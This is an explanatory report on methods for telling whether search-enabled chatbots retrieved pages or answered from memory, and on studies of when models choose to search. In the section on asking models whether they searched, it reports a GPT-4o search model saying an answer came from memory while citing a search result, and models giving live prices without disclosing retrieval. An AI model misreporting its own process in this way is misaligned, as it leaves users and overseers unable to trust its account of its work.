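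The form of a question also affects how easily a model can guess the answer. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave five commercial models multiple-choice questions about news from November 17 and 18, 2025. One asked which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. There are few precious metals, and the size of the fall is a further clue. An open-ended question that named the metal and asked how far it fell would be a far stricter test.

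A correct answer doesn't show where the model got the information. It could have come from an undisclosed search, harness instructions, an earlier turn, saved user memory or a hint in the question. A tester can rule out most of these other sources by starting a new conversation with memory turned off. Harness instructions are harder to exclude because providers don't publish all of them, but they are unlikely to contain an obscure share count. The event in the question should also fall well after the stated cut-off, in case the training data run slightly later than the developer says.

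A wrong answer is weaker evidence of recall than it may seem, because a search can return the wrong pages. Agent Ecosystem Testing, a small independent project, describes searches made through OpenAI's Responses API in March 2026 in *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw*. The model added "2023" or "October 2023" to some of its queries, including one about the latest developments in EU AI regulation. Such searches may find old pages and lead to an outdated answer that looks like recall.

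### How much a correct answer proves

The value of a correct answer as evidence of retrieval depends on how often the model would have been right without retrieving anything. Suppose 1,000 answers have empty logs and the model retrieved something for 30% of them. Nobody has measured this share, so the figure is only illustrative. Suppose also that the model is right 80% of the time when it retrieves.

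If the question is hard to guess, recall might produce the right answer only 2% of the time. The 300 answers with retrieval would then include 240 correct ones, and the 700 from recall would include 14. Since 240 of the 254 correct answers would involve retrieval, a correct answer would raise the probability of undisclosed retrieval from 30% to about 94%.

Now suppose recall is right 72% of the time, as GPT-5 mini was on the November news questions it chose to answer without search. Recall would produce 504 correct answers, so only 240 of the 744 correct answers would involve retrieval. That is about 32%, barely more than the 30% we started with. Both results come from Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

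P(retrieval | correct) = (0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × g)

Here, g is the probability that recall gives the right answer.

The 72% figure slightly understates how useful the test is, because it leaves out the questions that GPT-5 mini declined. Without search, the model attempted only 101 of 200 questions and was right on 37% of the full set. If we count a declined question as a failure whether or not the model retrieved anything, 37% is the fairer value for g. The probability of retrieval after a correct answer then rises to about 48%, which is still close to even.

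Wrong answers are also evidence. A wrong answer lowers the probability of retrieval from 30% to 8% on the question with a 2% chance of a correct guess, but only to 23% on the question with a 72% chance.

If we had started with a 5% probability of undisclosed retrieval instead of 30%, a correct answer to the hard question would have raised it to 68%, not 94%. Starting from 30%, correct answers to two hard questions would raise it above 99%, provided that the model either retrieved both answers or recalled both. With questions that recall gets right 72% of the time, it would take about 35 correct answers in a row to provide as much evidence as one correct answer to a hard question.

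### Repeating the question with search disabled

A tester can also ask the same question many times with search on and many times with it off. If the model is right in 18 of 20 attempts with search on and in none of 20 with it off, recall probably doesn't explain the correct answers. If it is right 18 times with search on and 17 times with it off, recall is enough to explain them, although the model may still have retrieved something.

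Pathirage and Srijomkwan's results include both patterns, across a whole set of news questions. GPT-5 mini answered 83% correctly with search available and 37% without it, while Mistral Small answered 42% and 39% correctly. Search evidently helped GPT-5 mini a lot and Mistral Small very little, but we can't tell from these totals where any one answer came from.

Turning off search can change other things too. For three of the five models, Pathirage and Srijomkwan got answers in one step without search and two steps with it, so the difference between the scores isn't due to search alone. A provider may also change its harness instructions when search is off. Some models can't be compared cleanly with search on and off. OpenAI's *GPT-4o Search Preview* describes a specialised model trained to search, so a tester who switched to the ordinary GPT-4o would change both the model and the search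 setting.

The tester also has to check that the setting they change disables all search. When `external_web_access` is set to "false" in OpenAI's Responses API, the model can still search saved pages. A tester who thought this setting turned search off would find that the answers stayed correct, and might wrongly conclude that the model knew them from training.

### Checking the links

When an answer includes a link, a tester can check whether the page exists and whether it is in the log. If the log lists the page, the provider has disclosed that retrieval. Otherwise, the page's date is often the best clue. A model is unlikely to have learned the address of an article published after its training cut-off, so a link to one is good evidence of undisclosed retrieval. However, a model could guess an address that follows a pattern from earlier years, such as one ending in "annual-report-2026".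 A link to a page from before the cut-off could have come from either training or retrieval.

If a link is broken, the model may have made it up, or the publisher may have moved or deleted the page, so the tester should look for an old copy in a web archive.

Even an invented link doesn't prove that the model answered from memory. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reports a study by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers took excerpts from ten articles from each of 20 publishers and asked eight AI search products to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 cited invented or broken addresses. For Grok 3, 154 citations from 200 prompts led to error pages. The problem was much rarer in the other products.

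Grok often supplied an invented address even when it had identified the right article. All the excerpts came from articles that appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search, so Grok may have found some of them by searching and then written the address incorrectly. The researchers ran each prompt once per product, in February 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often current products invent links.

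### Looking for wording shared with a recent page

If an answer repeats a long, unusual passage from a page published after the cut-off, the model probably retrieved that page or a copy of it. This test works even on saved answers that contain no links.

Wording shared with a recent page doesn't show retrieval when the passage is older than the page. Companies reuse descriptions of themselves in press releases for years, and a news article may quote an old speech. The tester therefore has to search for earlier uses of the wording and can't count a short or common phrase as evidence. A lack of shared wording is even weaker evidence against retrieval, because models usually paraphrase.

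A match also doesn't show which page the model read. The Tow Center found that Perplexity Pro cited republished versions of Texas Tribune articles for three of the ten excerpts, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the newspaper. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article, although *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler, the software that collects pages for it. In such cases, the wording would match the original article even though the model had read a copy.

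### Comparing tokens, charges and delay

Retrieved text adds to a model's input, which providers measure in tokens, short fragments of text. If a 20-word question produces an input count of several thousand tokens, the input contained more than the question. The rest may only have been harness instructions and a description of the search tool, so the tester needs to compare the count with the count for a similar question that the model answers without searching.

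The comparison works only if the provider includes retrieved text in the input token count. An older version of OpenAI's guide to search in the Responses API, which covers a search tool dated March 2025, says that tokens used by the search tool did not count towards the main model's usage. A search could therefore leave the input count unchanged, and anyone who used this test on those models would have mistaken retrieval for recall.

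Search charges are better evidence for people who can see the bill. OpenAI, for example, charged for each search by GPT-4o Search Preview in addition to tokens. But a bill with only daily totals won't show which answer a charge belongs to.

Searching takes time, but so do other things, so a slow response doesn't prove that a model searched. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, ChatGPT-interpreted* compared response times for the smaller GPT-4o search model when it took in a little web content and when it took in a lot. Over three runs, responses took 2.9 to 4.7 seconds with little content and 4.5 to 8.2 seconds with a lot, so the ranges overlapped. In one run of the project's Responses API tests, the setting for more content was faster.

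Long answers, heavy traffic and extended reasoning can also slow a model down, so delay is useful evidence of retrieval only when averaged over many runs.

### Planting a string on a web page

In a stricter test, the tester publishes a made-up string that appears nowhere else, such as the product code of an imaginary lamp, on a web page they control, and gives search engines time to find it. The tester then asks the model for the lamp's code. If the model answers correctly, text from the page must have reached it after publication. The server's visitor records may also show when software fetched the page.

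A cache can defeat the second part of the test. If the provider saved the page a week ago, the model can read the saved copy, and the server will record no visit when the tester asks the question. Someone who checked only the visitor records would conclude that the model hadn't retrieved anything. One solution is to give each visitor a different code and record who received which. The code in the answer then identifies the visit that produced the saved copy, even if it happened weeks earlier.

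A website owner may still be unable to tell who the visitor was. Of the eight products in the Tow Center's study, five had crawlers whose names were public. The other three, DeepSeek, Grok 2 and Grok 3, did not, so an owner could not have identified their visits by name. If a product read a copy of the page on another site, the owner of the original would see no visit at all.

A visit without the code in the answer is ambiguous, since the provider may only have been updating its index. If there is neither a visit nor a code, the search tool may not have found the page. The test can prove that a system can retrieve pages without logging them, but it can't show that the system did so for an earlier question from another user.

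### Asking the model whether it searched

A model's own answer about whether it searched is weak evidence. It generates that answer as it does any other text, by predicting what should come next, and it has no access to the provider's records unless the provider puts them in its input. If retrieved text arrives without a clear label, the model may have no reliable way to distinguish it from what it learned in training.

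Asking a model afterwards whether it searched can add to the confusion. According to the older version of OpenAI's guide, the tokens used by the search tool did not carry over from one turn to the next. If a user then asked, "Did you look that up?", the model would be able to see its previous answer but not the search results behind it.

Agent Ecosystem Testing asked the smaller GPT-4o search model to describe its own searches. In all three runs of a question about a fixed fact, the responses stated that the answer came from memory, but one also came with a citation to Britannica. The API normally adds a citation only for a page in the search results.

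The project's finding that the model exaggerated its searches is less convincing. In one run, the answer included a claim of "12 distinct sources" but cited only a YouTube video. The model could have read 12 pages and cited one. When the project ran its tests through the Responses API, which can return the full list of sources, every successful search that wasn't restricted to particular websites returned exactly 12, so the claim may well have been right. An outsider can't tell a model's true reports about its searches from false ones without other evidence, and that evidence would usually be enough without the report.

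### The weather in San Francisco

One answer in the Search Arena data, from a GPT-4o search model, gives the weather in San Francisco at 4:49 PM on March 18, 2025. OpenAI lists October 1, 2023 as the knowledge cut-off for GPT-4o Search Preview, so the model cannot have learned that afternoon's weather in training.

However, the model could have guessed. San Francisco is often mild and partly cloudy in March, and the date and time could have come from harness instructions. Comparing the answer with a weather station's records for that hour would be a better test. A match on temperature, humidity and wind would make a guess very unlikely, but the case for retrieval would be much weaker if the answer was plausible and didn't match.

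Interpreting this answer requires the raw record in the public dataset, because the text alone doesn't show whether a search was logged. If the log lists a weather page, the model ran an ordinary search that OpenAI disclosed. If the log is empty and the details match the station's records, the answer is a clear example of undisclosed retrieval, and Strauss and colleagues' method would have counted it among the answers with no page visited.

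An empty log would not be surprising, because the data could have come from OpenAI's live weather feed. That feed appears only in the full list of sources, which Chat Completions doesn't return. But OpenAI's description of the feed dates from late 2026, so it doesn't establish that GPT-4o used the feed in March 2025.

Agent Ecosystem Testing found very similar behavior with live prices when it asked the smaller GPT-4o search model for the price of bitcoin three times. In two of the runs, the model gave an accurate current price without citing anything. Bitcoin's price changes too much for a model to have learned the current one years earlier, so it must have obtained the price from outside. Anyone relying on citations would have classified both answers as recall.

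### Did GPT-4o skip the search in 24% of answers?

The bitcoin answers are directly relevant to the finding that 24% of GPT-4o's Search Arena answers had no page in the log. Those logs could reflect decisions not to search, depending on which of OpenAI's two search routes the site used and whether that route always searched at the time.

Miroyan and colleagues almost certainly used Chat Completions rather than the Responses API. They don't name the interface, but they list `gpt-4o-search-preview` and its smaller version among the site's models, and OpenAI describes both as models for Chat Completions.

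The second point remains open. OpenAI now says Chat Completions always retrieves something. Agent Ecosystem Testing also says the smaller GPT-4o search model "always searches", so that description isn't limited to the newer model OpenAI now recommends. But neither source shows what OpenAI promised in March and April 2025. OpenAI's older guide covers the Responses API and doesn't address the question for Chat Completions.

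If the promise already applied and OpenAI kept it, all 1,242 answers with empty logs involved a search. They either drew on the search without linking to a page, or the search found nothing useful. If the promise didn't apply yet, some of the answers could have come from recall.

Agent Ecosystem Testing's results don't resolve this. Four of its 24 responses from the smaller model had no citations. Two of the four gave accurate bitcoin prices, which required retrieval. The other two answered the question about a fixed fact, and the project concluded that the model had skipped the search because the citations were missing and the model said it had answered from memory. The bitcoin prices and the Britannica citation show that neither kind of evidence is reliable.

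The safest reading of the Search Arena data is that GPT-4o gave between zero and 24% of its answers without searching, assuming every logged page came from a search. The site's bills from spring 2025 might narrow this range, since OpenAI charged for each search. If there were far fewer charges than requests, some of the answers probably came from recall.

### The links missing from GPT-4o's logs

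Strauss and colleagues also found that 7% of GPT-4o's citations were missing from its logs. They offer two explanations for these ungrounded citations. OpenAI may have removed log entries for pages that the model had read, or the model may have written web addresses that it remembered from training.

Strauss and colleagues already suspected that OpenAI had trimmed its logs, because its own search interface showed far more page visits, and they count the missing links as further support. But the missing links are hard to reconcile with their suggestion that OpenAI logged only the pages that GPT-4o cited. Such a log should include every cited page, so ungrounded citations would appear only if OpenAI had also dropped some of the pages that the answers linked to.

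OpenAI's description of its citations points more towards memory. According to its current guide, the model by default cites addresses from the search results, and the API returns a separate record of each cited page. If the system worked this way in 2025 and the logs came from those records, a link without a record probably didn't come from the search results. The model might have remembered the address or made it up. The Tow Center's study found that search products invented links at the time, but that ChatGPT did so much less often than Gemini and Grok 3.

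Some of the missing links may come from users, who can paste an address into a prompt and ask for a summary, and the model may repeat the address in its answer. Others may only seem to be missing because two versions of an address can lead to the same page. Removing tracking codes, as Strauss and colleagues did, would not catch every redirect or alternative spelling.

The dates of the linked pages could separate many of these cases. If most of the missing links led to articles from 2024 and 2025, after the model's cut-off, trimming would be the more likely explanation. Links to pages that never existed would suggest that the model invented them, while links to well-known older pages would leave the question open. Strauss and colleagues report only the overall 7%, which could reflect any mixture of the three explanations.

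## Why a model decides not to search

When search is optional and the log is accurate, an empty log means the model wrote an answer instead of a search call. The harness instructions, the model's training, its confidence in what it remembers and the wording of the question all influence that choice.

Searching every time would not be ideal, because searches cost money and take time, and the results can mislead. According to *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), search raised models' accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0%, but made them 12.8% less accurate at declining questions that have no answer.

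### The same 1,000 prompts

Amani and colleagues studied search decisions in ordinary use and in a controlled test. To study ordinary use, they collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, so the researchers recruited users through a site for paid study participants and asked them to request and donate their chat histories. ChatGPT accounted for 143,730 of the conversations, and about 9,000 came from each of the other three services.

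In these conversations, ChatGPT searched in response to 6.1% of user messages, Grok 5.6%, DeepSeek 4.8% and Claude 2.6%. The rates rose over time on all four platforms, so these averages understate recent use. The models searched often for questions about travel, weather and shopping, and seldom for questions about programming, mathematics and language.

People use different chatbots for different things, so these rates don't show which model searches most readily. Amani and colleagues removed that difference by sending the same 1,000 prompts to four models through the providers' APIs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on 825 prompts, Grok-4.3 on 766, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, and GPT-5.3-chat on 140. Claude had the lowest rate in the donated conversations but the highest in this test, so a chatbot's overall search rate is a poor guide to whether its model would search on a given question.

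The test doesn't give normal search rates either, because the researchers took all the prompts from ChatGPT conversations and chose them so that ChatGPT had originally searched on exactly half. GPT-5.3-chat must have skipped the search on at least 360 of the 500 prompts where ChatGPT had searched. Those skips weren't necessarily mistakes, and neither were ChatGPT's searches. The original conversations may have been handled by other models, which had ChatGPT's own harness instructions.

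### Swapping the instructions

To separate the effect of harness instructions from that of the model, Amani and colleagues gave three OpenAI models each other's rules about when to search. They used copies that outsiders had extracted from the models and posted online, which may not match OpenAI's text exactly. The table shows how many of the 1,000 prompts led to a search.

| Model | With GPT-5.3-chat's rules | With GPT-4.1-mini's rules | With o4-mini's rules |
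|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

o4-mini's rules require a search whenever the model is even slightly unsure that its knowledge is current, and they include the line "Err on the side of over-browsing". GPT-5.3-chat's rules cover more situations that call for a search, but they also list some that don't, such as greetings, creative writing and translating text the user has supplied. When o4-mini was given these rules instead of its own, its searches fell by about a quarter, from 634 to 478. The list of exceptions may be the reason, because GPT-4.1-mini's rules have no such list and left o4-mini's searches almost unchanged at 640. Amani and colleagues didn't test the list separately.

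The model mattered more than the rules. Even with o4-mini's rules, GPT-5.3-chat searched on only 169 prompts, while o4-mini searched on 634. Most of the difference must therefore come from training. However, the experiment may understate the effect of instructions, since OpenAI could be adding its own instructions that developers can't remove.

### Teaching a model when to search

Reinforcement learning can give a model habits about when to search. In this kind of training, the model attempts a question several times, a program gives each attempt a reward, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. The search habits the model learns therefore depend on what the program rewards.

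Search-R1, an early method for training models to search, gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, no matter how often the model searches. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a model that other researchers had trained this way. It searched on every question, although it could have answered 27.6% of them from memory.

An obvious remedy is to charge for searches. In one version that Lin and colleagues tried, a wrong answer still earns 0, and a correct one earns

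reward = 1 − 0.05 × number of searches

A correct answer after two searches is then worth 0.90, compared with 1 for a correct answer from memory. The model can therefore learn to search less, even on questions it can't answer without searching.

Lin and colleagues' method, AdaSearch, first trains the model to answer questions and then to decide whether to search. In the first stage, the model attempts each question under two sets of instructions, one limiting it to its own knowledge and the other allowing it to search. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, with no penalty for searching. The training software compares each attempt only with others made under the same instructions, so an answer from memory isn't compared with an answer from a search.

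In the second stage, the model first answers each training question several times without search, and the researchers calculate the share of correct answers. If the share is at least 0.5, they label the question "yes", meaning that the model's own knowledge is sufficient. Otherwise they label it "no". The model then learns to predict these labels. It reads a question, reasons about whether it can answer without search, and writes "yes" or "no". A prediction scores 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

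Once trained, the model makes this prediction before it answers. If it predicts "yes", it gets the instructions for answering from memory. If it predicts "no", it gets the instructions that allow a search.

Lin and colleagues trained small models on 8,192 questions, half of them easy and half hard, and tested them on seven sets of factual questions. The search tool covered a copy of Wikipedia from 2018. These are the average results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion weights:

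| Training method | Correct answers | Searches per question | Skipped searches that were unnecessary | Unnecessary searches that the model skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1% | 1.64 | Almost none skipped | 0% |
| Charge for each search | 33.2% | 0.77 | 36.1% | 76.8% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 1.08 | 45.1% | 68.8% |

In the last two columns, a search was unnecessary if the model could answer correctly from memory. Statisticians call these two measures precision and recall, and Lin and colleagues combine them into a single score called F1:

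F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model gets a high F1 score only if its precision and recall are both high. AdaSearch averaged 54.0 out of 100, compared with 47.3 for the method that penalizes each search and 0.1 for Search-R1. It used 34% fewer searches than Search-R1 and was about two percentage points less accurate. On a small Llama model, AdaSearch had an F1 score of 60.6 and an accuracy of 39.0%, compared with 40.7% accuracy for Search-R1.

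When the Qwen model skipped a search after AdaSearch training, its own knowledge was enough only 45% of the time. For the Llama model, this precision figure was 53%. Roughly half of the skipped searches were therefore scored as mistakes, though some of these may be differences in wording, because the scoring required an exact match with a listed answer.

A developer can make the model more cautious by raising the threshold for a "yes" label. With a threshold of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the Qwen model's precision rose to 55.9%, and it made 1.21 searches per question. It also searched for many more things it already knew.

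Some of the mistakes happen because the model misremembers a fact and doesn't realize it needs to search. When Lin and colleagues asked who wrote *Lady Audley's Secret*, the model named "Mrs. Wilkie Collins" in its reasoning, concluded that it knew enough, and gave that name as its answer without searching. The author was Mary Elizabeth Braddon. When they asked which civil parish the village of Southrey belongs to, the model recalled nothing useful, so it searched and found the right answer, Bardney.

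The method has another weakness on current affairs, which a test on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia can't reveal. The labels record what the model could answer at the time of training. Suppose the training questions included "Who heads company X?" while Adler still had the job. The model would answer correctly, the label would be "yes", and training would reward it for not searching. If it still didn't search after Brandt took over in September, its answer would be outdated.

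*SAAS* (2026) describes a later method that goes back to penalizing searches, but more selectively. The method applies a penalty only when the final answer is fully correct. It then penalizes every search on questions the model can answer without searching, but only searches beyond the minimum number on questions that require searching. If it is unclear which kind a question is, it penalizes none. This avoids discouraging searches that the model needs, but it still depends on sorting the training questions correctly.

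These methods show how training can make a model more or less likely to search, but not how OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI trained the models that Amani and colleagues tested.

### What confidence can and can't signal

Models don't know exactly which questions they can answer without searching, which makes the decision harder. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared when seven models chose to search with when they needed to. In one task, each model described 500 people, things and other subjects from real ChatGPT conversations. Each did this without search, with compulsory search, and with a free choice. A language model then scored the facts in each description from 0 to 1.

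OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 when it had to search every time. When it could choose, it searched on 32% of the subjects and scored 0.85, the same as without search. Picking the better of the searched and unsearched descriptions for each subject would have given 0.94. Some of that gain is luck, because the better of two imperfect attempts tends to beat either one, but the comparison suggests that searching helped with some subjects and hurt with others, and GPT-5.5 didn't reliably tell which were which.

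Mistral-Small-3.1 never searched when it had the choice. It scored 0.70, compared with 0.83 when it had to search. At the other extreme, a small Llama model searched on every subject.

Wu and colleagues also asked the models whether they knew the answer or needed help, without mentioning any search tool. The replies didn't consistently predict whether a model would search. GPT-OSS-120B mostly searched when it had reported needing help, but GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after reporting that it didn't need any.

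As a model reads a question, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which it uses to produce its next words. Wu and colleagues trained a small program to predict from these numbers whether the model would need help. For most of the six models whose hidden states they could read, the program was more accurate than the model's own report. When the program decided whether Mistral-Small-3.1 should search, the model searched on 73% of the subjects and its score rose from 0.70 to 0.79. The model's hidden states contained a usable signal that it lacked knowledge, but that signal hadn't led it to search on its own.

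However, a signal of missing knowledge is of limited use for facts that have changed. A model that learned from years of news reports that Adler heads company X has an answer stored, even if someone else now holds the job. Elbadry and colleagues found that measures of uncertainty were about as good as chance at identifying outdated facts, which suggests that the model's confidence would give no warning. The model would have to infer from the question that the answer might have changed.

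### Common knowledge and news

Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested whether models search when they need to and answer directly when they don't. They used 200 questions about news from November 2025 and 200 common-knowledge questions. As far as the researchers knew, the news came after the training cut-offs of all five models. A language model wrote the news questions from articles. Each question had one correct answer, three wrong ones and a fifth option, "Not enough information to answer".

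One common-knowledge question asked which international agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms. With search turned off, every model answered at least 98.5% of the common-knowledge questions correctly, so the models had little need to search for them. Searching was the right decision for the news questions.

The researchers combined the outcomes into two scores, each running from −1 to 1. The Net Awareness Score, or NAS, covers the news questions:

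NAS = (aware responses − unaware responses) / number of news questions

When search is available, a response is aware if the model searches and answers correctly. It is unaware if the model doesn't search and either answers wrongly, chooses the fifth option, or gives the right answer for a faulty reason. All other responses count as zero, including searches that don't lead to the right answer and correct, well-reasoned answers from memory.

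The Knowledge Integrity Score, or KIS, covers the common-knowledge questions:

KIS = (confident and correct responses − wasteful responses) / number of common-knowledge questions

Here the model gains a point for a correct, well-reasoned answer without a search, and loses a point for searching or choosing the fifth option. When search is turned off, the scoring changes so that choosing the fifth option on a news question counts as aware, and answering a common-knowledge question incorrectly counts as wasteful.

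These are the results with search available, excluding Gemini 2.5 Flash. A time cue is a word or number in the question that points to a recent date.

| Model | Searched, common knowledge | Searched, all news | Searched, news with a time cue | Searched, news without a time cue | NAS | KIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 92% | 98% | 82% | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 99% | 77% | 0.73 | 0.76 |
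| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 34% | 2% | −0.51 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (doubtful) | 11% | 64% | 62% | 66% | −0.15 | 0.42 |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast each searched on at least 90% of the news questions but on only two of the 200 common-knowledge questions. Their KIS falls short of 1 mainly because another language model, used as a judge, rejected many of the reasons they gave for correct answers. Nobody checked the judge's decisions against human opinion. Without the judge, their KIS would be 0.98 and 0.97.

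Mistral Small searched too little. It didn't search on 152 of 191 usable news questions, and on 90 of those it chose "Not enough information to answer", even though it could have searched for more. It answered another 42 correctly and 20 wrongly. On the 39 questions where it did search, it was right 38 times. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in another version of Mistral Small, where a signal of missing knowledge didn't lead to a search.

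Many of the questions about news could be guessed. GPT-5 mini correctly answered 72% of the news questions it chose to answer without searching, and the other models scored between 69% and 79%. Random guessing among four options would give 25%. For a question about the date when Monster Beverage's share price was highest in the past year, the correct answer was the latest of the four dates. Skipping a search on a question like that is not necessarily a bad decision.

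### Faults in the test

Pathirage and Srijomkwan report several serious faults in their own study. Their program detected searches differently for each provider. For Gemini, it recorded a search whenever the response contained at least one candidate answer. Every response did, so the program marked Gemini as searching on all 400 questions, and the resulting KIS of −1 is meaningless.

The program recorded a search for Claude 3.5 Haiku when the response had more than one block of content, but nobody verified that this reliably indicated a search. Haiku chose the fifth option after 79 of its 124 apparent searches on news questions, and in 31 of those cases its stated reason referred to a "future" or "fictional" date. The search results may never have reached the step that produced its final answer.

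The signs of a search for the other three models look plausible from the code, but the researchers can't check them because they didn't save the raw responses. For Grok, the sign was citations in the response. If Grok searched but the API returned no citations, the program would have recorded a missed search. The same error can affect the Search Arena figures.

The models also received different prompts. Pathirage and Srijomkwan meant to tell every model to search only for current information or "obscure facts you do not know", but a programming error left this sentence out of GPT-5 mini's prompt. Mistral Small's prompt included it, so the instructions may partly explain the gap between the two models' search rates. They probably don't explain all of it, because Grok 4 Fast also received the sentence and still searched on 90% of the news questions. However, Grok's prompt also contained a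 stray line about extracting invoice data.

Some questions were faulty. A few referred to "the article" without identifying it, and at least one had an impossible date in its answer. Each model received each question only once with search on and once with it off, so the results don't show how much a model's decisions vary between attempts.

### Time cues

After the test, Pathirage and Srijomkwan noticed that 117 of the 200 news questions contained a time cue, such as a recent year, "November", "latest" or "current". Only one common-knowledge question had such a cue. A model could therefore do fairly well on both sets by searching only when a question contained a time cue.

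Both models searched more often when the question contained a cue. GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of questions with a cue and 82% of those without one, and Grok 4 Fast searched on 99% and 77%. These rates imply that 15 of GPT-5 mini's 17 missed searches, and 19 of Grok's 20, were on questions without a cue. Both models had an NAS of about 0.84 with a cue and a little under 0.6 without one.

But cues can't fully explain why models search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast still searched on about four in five news questions that had no cue, compared with one in a hundred common-knowledge questions. Something else about the news questions, perhaps an unfamiliar name or an unusually precise figure, must have prompted most of those searches.

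The comparison also doesn't prove that adding a cue would trigger a search, because the questions with and without cues differed in other ways. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test, which changed only the wording of questions given to systems that can retrieve text from Wikipedia. People rewrote each of 600 questions twice without changing the meaning. For one 32-billion-parameter model, the rewrites reversed the decision on whether to retrieve in up to 55% of cases.

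Spelling mistakes were also associated with high rates of skipped retrieval, up to 9.4% of cases, on questions the model couldn't answer alone. When the researchers added spelling mistakes to one set of multi-step questions, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 50.6%. The experiment didn't test commercial chatbots or look at time cues in particular, but it shows that wording alone can change whether a model searches.

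The word "current" in "Who is the current head of company X?" is a cue to search. "Who heads company X?" means the same thing but lacks that cue. A model that clearly remembers Adler as the head would have little reason to search, since neither its memory nor the wording would suggest a recent change.

### How good are the decisions?

Amani and colleagues reached a fairly favourable view of models' restraint. They had a language model rate the answers to their 1,000 prompts from 1 to 5 for factuality, completeness and relevance. For every prompt on which a model had searched, they also obtained an answer with search turned off. The factuality scores were:

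| Model | Prompts searched | Searched prompts, with search | Same prompts, search off | Prompts the model chose not to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

Search improved factuality for three of the models. Claude searched the most. Its answers were more complete with search than without, but slightly less factual and less relevant. At least some of its 825 searches were probably unnecessary.

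Every model scored highest on the prompts it chose not to search. Amani and colleagues conclude that models are quite good at judging when they don't need a search, but the scores also fit a simpler explanation, that the unsearched prompts were easier. To distinguish between the two, the researchers would have had to force a search on those prompts and check whether the answers improved.

The average score can also be high even if a few decisions not to search were bad. Suppose that 43 of the 860 answers GPT-5.3-chat gave without searching were badly outdated and scored 1. If the other 817 averaged 4.13, the overall average would still be 3.97.

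The rating method might not catch outdated answers. The judge model's prompt contained only the user's question and the model's answer, so unless the judge could search, it had to rely on what it had learned in training. When three people rated 30 of the answers, the judge's factuality score was within one point of their median only 67% of the time, even though a one-point margin is loose on a five-point scale. The three people's factuality ratings also agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict.

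Pathirage and Srijomkwan's common-knowledge questions are better evidence that models skip unnecessary searches, because the models could demonstrably answer them without searching. GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 Fast and Mistral Small almost never searched for the answers, but those answers were textbook facts unlikely to change. The news questions without a time cue were a harder test, and even the two best models failed to search about one in five times when they needed to.

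The two findings are compatible. Most questions people ask a chatbot don't depend on recent events, so a model that usually answers from memory will usually be right to do so. Its mistakes will be concentrated in the minority of questions where something has changed and the wording doesn't hint at it. Those questions have little effect on an overall quality score, but they may include many of the ones that matter to someone who uses a chatbot to follow current affairs.

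Missed searches led to few wrong answers in Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test. Of the 17 news questions GPT-5 mini didn't search, it answered 11 correctly, declined four and got two wrong. Grok 4 Fast answered 11 of its 20 correctly, declined seven and also got two wrong. But each question gave the models four answers to choose from and an easy way to decline, unlike a question such as "Who heads company X?" typed into a chatbot.

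## When a search is recorded but the answer comes from memory

A search log, even an empty one, doesn't prove whether a model answered from memory or from pages it found. A model can run several searches, cite some of the pages it finds, and still give the answer it would have given without them.

### Cause, support and citation

A page caused a claim if the model would have written something different without the page. A page supports a claim if a reader can open it and find the claim backed up. An answer cites a page if it puts a link to the page beside the claim, even if the page neither caused nor supports the claim. Readers can see citations and check support, but neither the answer nor the log shows whether a page caused a claim.

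Suppose that in August 2026, while Adler is chief executive of company X, a user asks a model who holds the job. The model searches for "Adler company X chief executive", finds that month's press release and cites it. The answer is correct and the page supports it, but the model already had Adler's name from training. If the user asks again in December, after Brandt has taken over, the same query will tend to find pages about Adler, and the model may cite the August press release for an answer that is out of date.

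*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the page, the page supports the statement, and the page causally affected the statement. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved text to answer from.) For example, a model that already knows the capital of Germany can cite a page that names Berlin as the capital, or one that only praises Berlin's nightlife. Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then attaches a page that seems to fit.

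The obvious way to test whether a page caused an answer is to remove the page and run the model again. Because a model's output can vary between runs, *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes a setup that turns off random sampling, uses identical hardware and considers only documents the model was shown. Even then, the test can miss a cause. If the model remembers the name Adler and also reads it on a page, removing the page won't change the answer, although the page may have contributed to it.

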